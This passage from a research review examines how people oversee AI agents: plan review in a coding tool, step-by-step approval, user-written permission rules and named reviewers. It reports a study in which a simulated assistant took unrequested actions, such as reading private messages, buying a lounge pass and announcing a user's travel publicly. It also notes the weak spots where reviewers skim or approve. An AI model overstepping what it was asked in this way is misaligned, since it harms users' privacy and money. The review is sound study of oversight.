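| Trust, out of 5 | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Sense of control, out of 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Results that passed the task's tests | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Developers' requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Developers' trust and sense of control rose, but every result passed the same tests, and so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. Developers also scored no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since one program passed them all without the planned web and mobile changes. Agents did follow the developers' own requests more faithfully, which is better evidence that the tool helped, but the comparison is rough because the two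 sets of requests differed in both kind and number.

A better layout did not ensure a thorough review. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer made no comment or request. Felder and colleagues had earlier interviewed ten software practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent reading them or simply approved them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They often had a reason, such as being able to undo the work or inspect the code later. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

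### Approving actions one at a time

A finished record is hard to check, so people who skip the plan may not catch mistakes later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), users who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with serious effects. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a spreadsheet agent that let 16 people inspect and change each step as it happened. The participants found errors that, according to the study, a review afterwards would have missed. This fits the travel task, where checking actions helped but editing the plan did not.

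Approving every action takes attention, so *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) examined whether people could set rules in advance instead. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third set rules to allow, refuse or ask about four types of action, such as spending money.

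| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60 percent | 18 | 142 seconds |
| AI reviewer refers some | 54 percent | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 40 percent | 11 | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection and did not reliably save time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so people in that group approved unrequested actions that the system had correctly flagged.

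Some approvals were reasonable. Most people in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan later added participants to the rules group without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even so, about a fifth of those who approved every action let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, which presumably few of them wanted.

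### Named responsibility and review standards

An organisation can also change who reviews an agent's work and what the reviewer has to check. Making one named person responsible for each agent could increase checking, because reviewers have more reason to check when they bear more of the loss from errors.

The evidence that naming a reviewer helps is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on accountability as well as on the task and the interface. But neither the robot experiment nor the experiment with managers showed that people who feel more responsible check more carefully. A named reviewer who has 50 agents to oversee and no time to check their work may be easier to blame without catching more errors. A direct test would assign some teams a named reviewer and have others share responsibility, then count the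 errors each team missed and the sound work it rejected.

Review standards were partly tested in Waypoint, where developers and the agent wrote down criteria that each program had to meet. The 16 plans contained 210 criteria. The agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence, but the other 49 required human judgement, and nobody assessed them during the study. A standard therefore has to specify who will check the criteria that a machine can't. Felder and colleagues also recommend that records distinguish the agent's account of its work from an independent check.

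Standards are more likely to work if they are easy to follow. In an experiment described in the safety report, 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data, and they were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An organisation that makes reviewers fill in a form for every error they report, but not for every approval, gives them an incentive to approve because it is quicker.

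### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

All these measures depend on someone eventually being able to say whether the machine was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this is often impossible for the decisions people now bring to AI. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker followed correct advice, but we can't tell from that whether the decision was good.

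Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want, from large-world problems, where some of this is unknown or changing. Calibration suits small-world problems. In large-world problems, there may be no correct answer to compare the advice with, and talking with an AI may change what the person wants. They also point out that following advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. They want AI to help people work out their goals and choose how to decide, as well as recommend an option.

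They expect some readers to reply that calibration only needs a better definition, such as Guo and colleagues' measure. They answer that this measure works only after someone has decided what counts as a good result. The point is fair, and it limits the four-cell table, which can't be filled in for a question like which career to choose. They also admit that their alternative is hard to apply, since few people would call the hiker's decision a success, however well the hiker had reasoned.

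The hiking example undermines the idea of calibration less than it seems to, because the tool was built to find the shortest path, and a hiker who knew that would have trusted it about distance but not about safety. Lee and See already count a machine's purpose among the grounds for trust. The objection is stronger for an AI agent given a broad instruction such as "plan my trip", because the user may not know what they want until they see a proposal. Even then, the user can trust the agent too much on questions that have right answers, such as whether the hotel is within budget and whether the flights connect.
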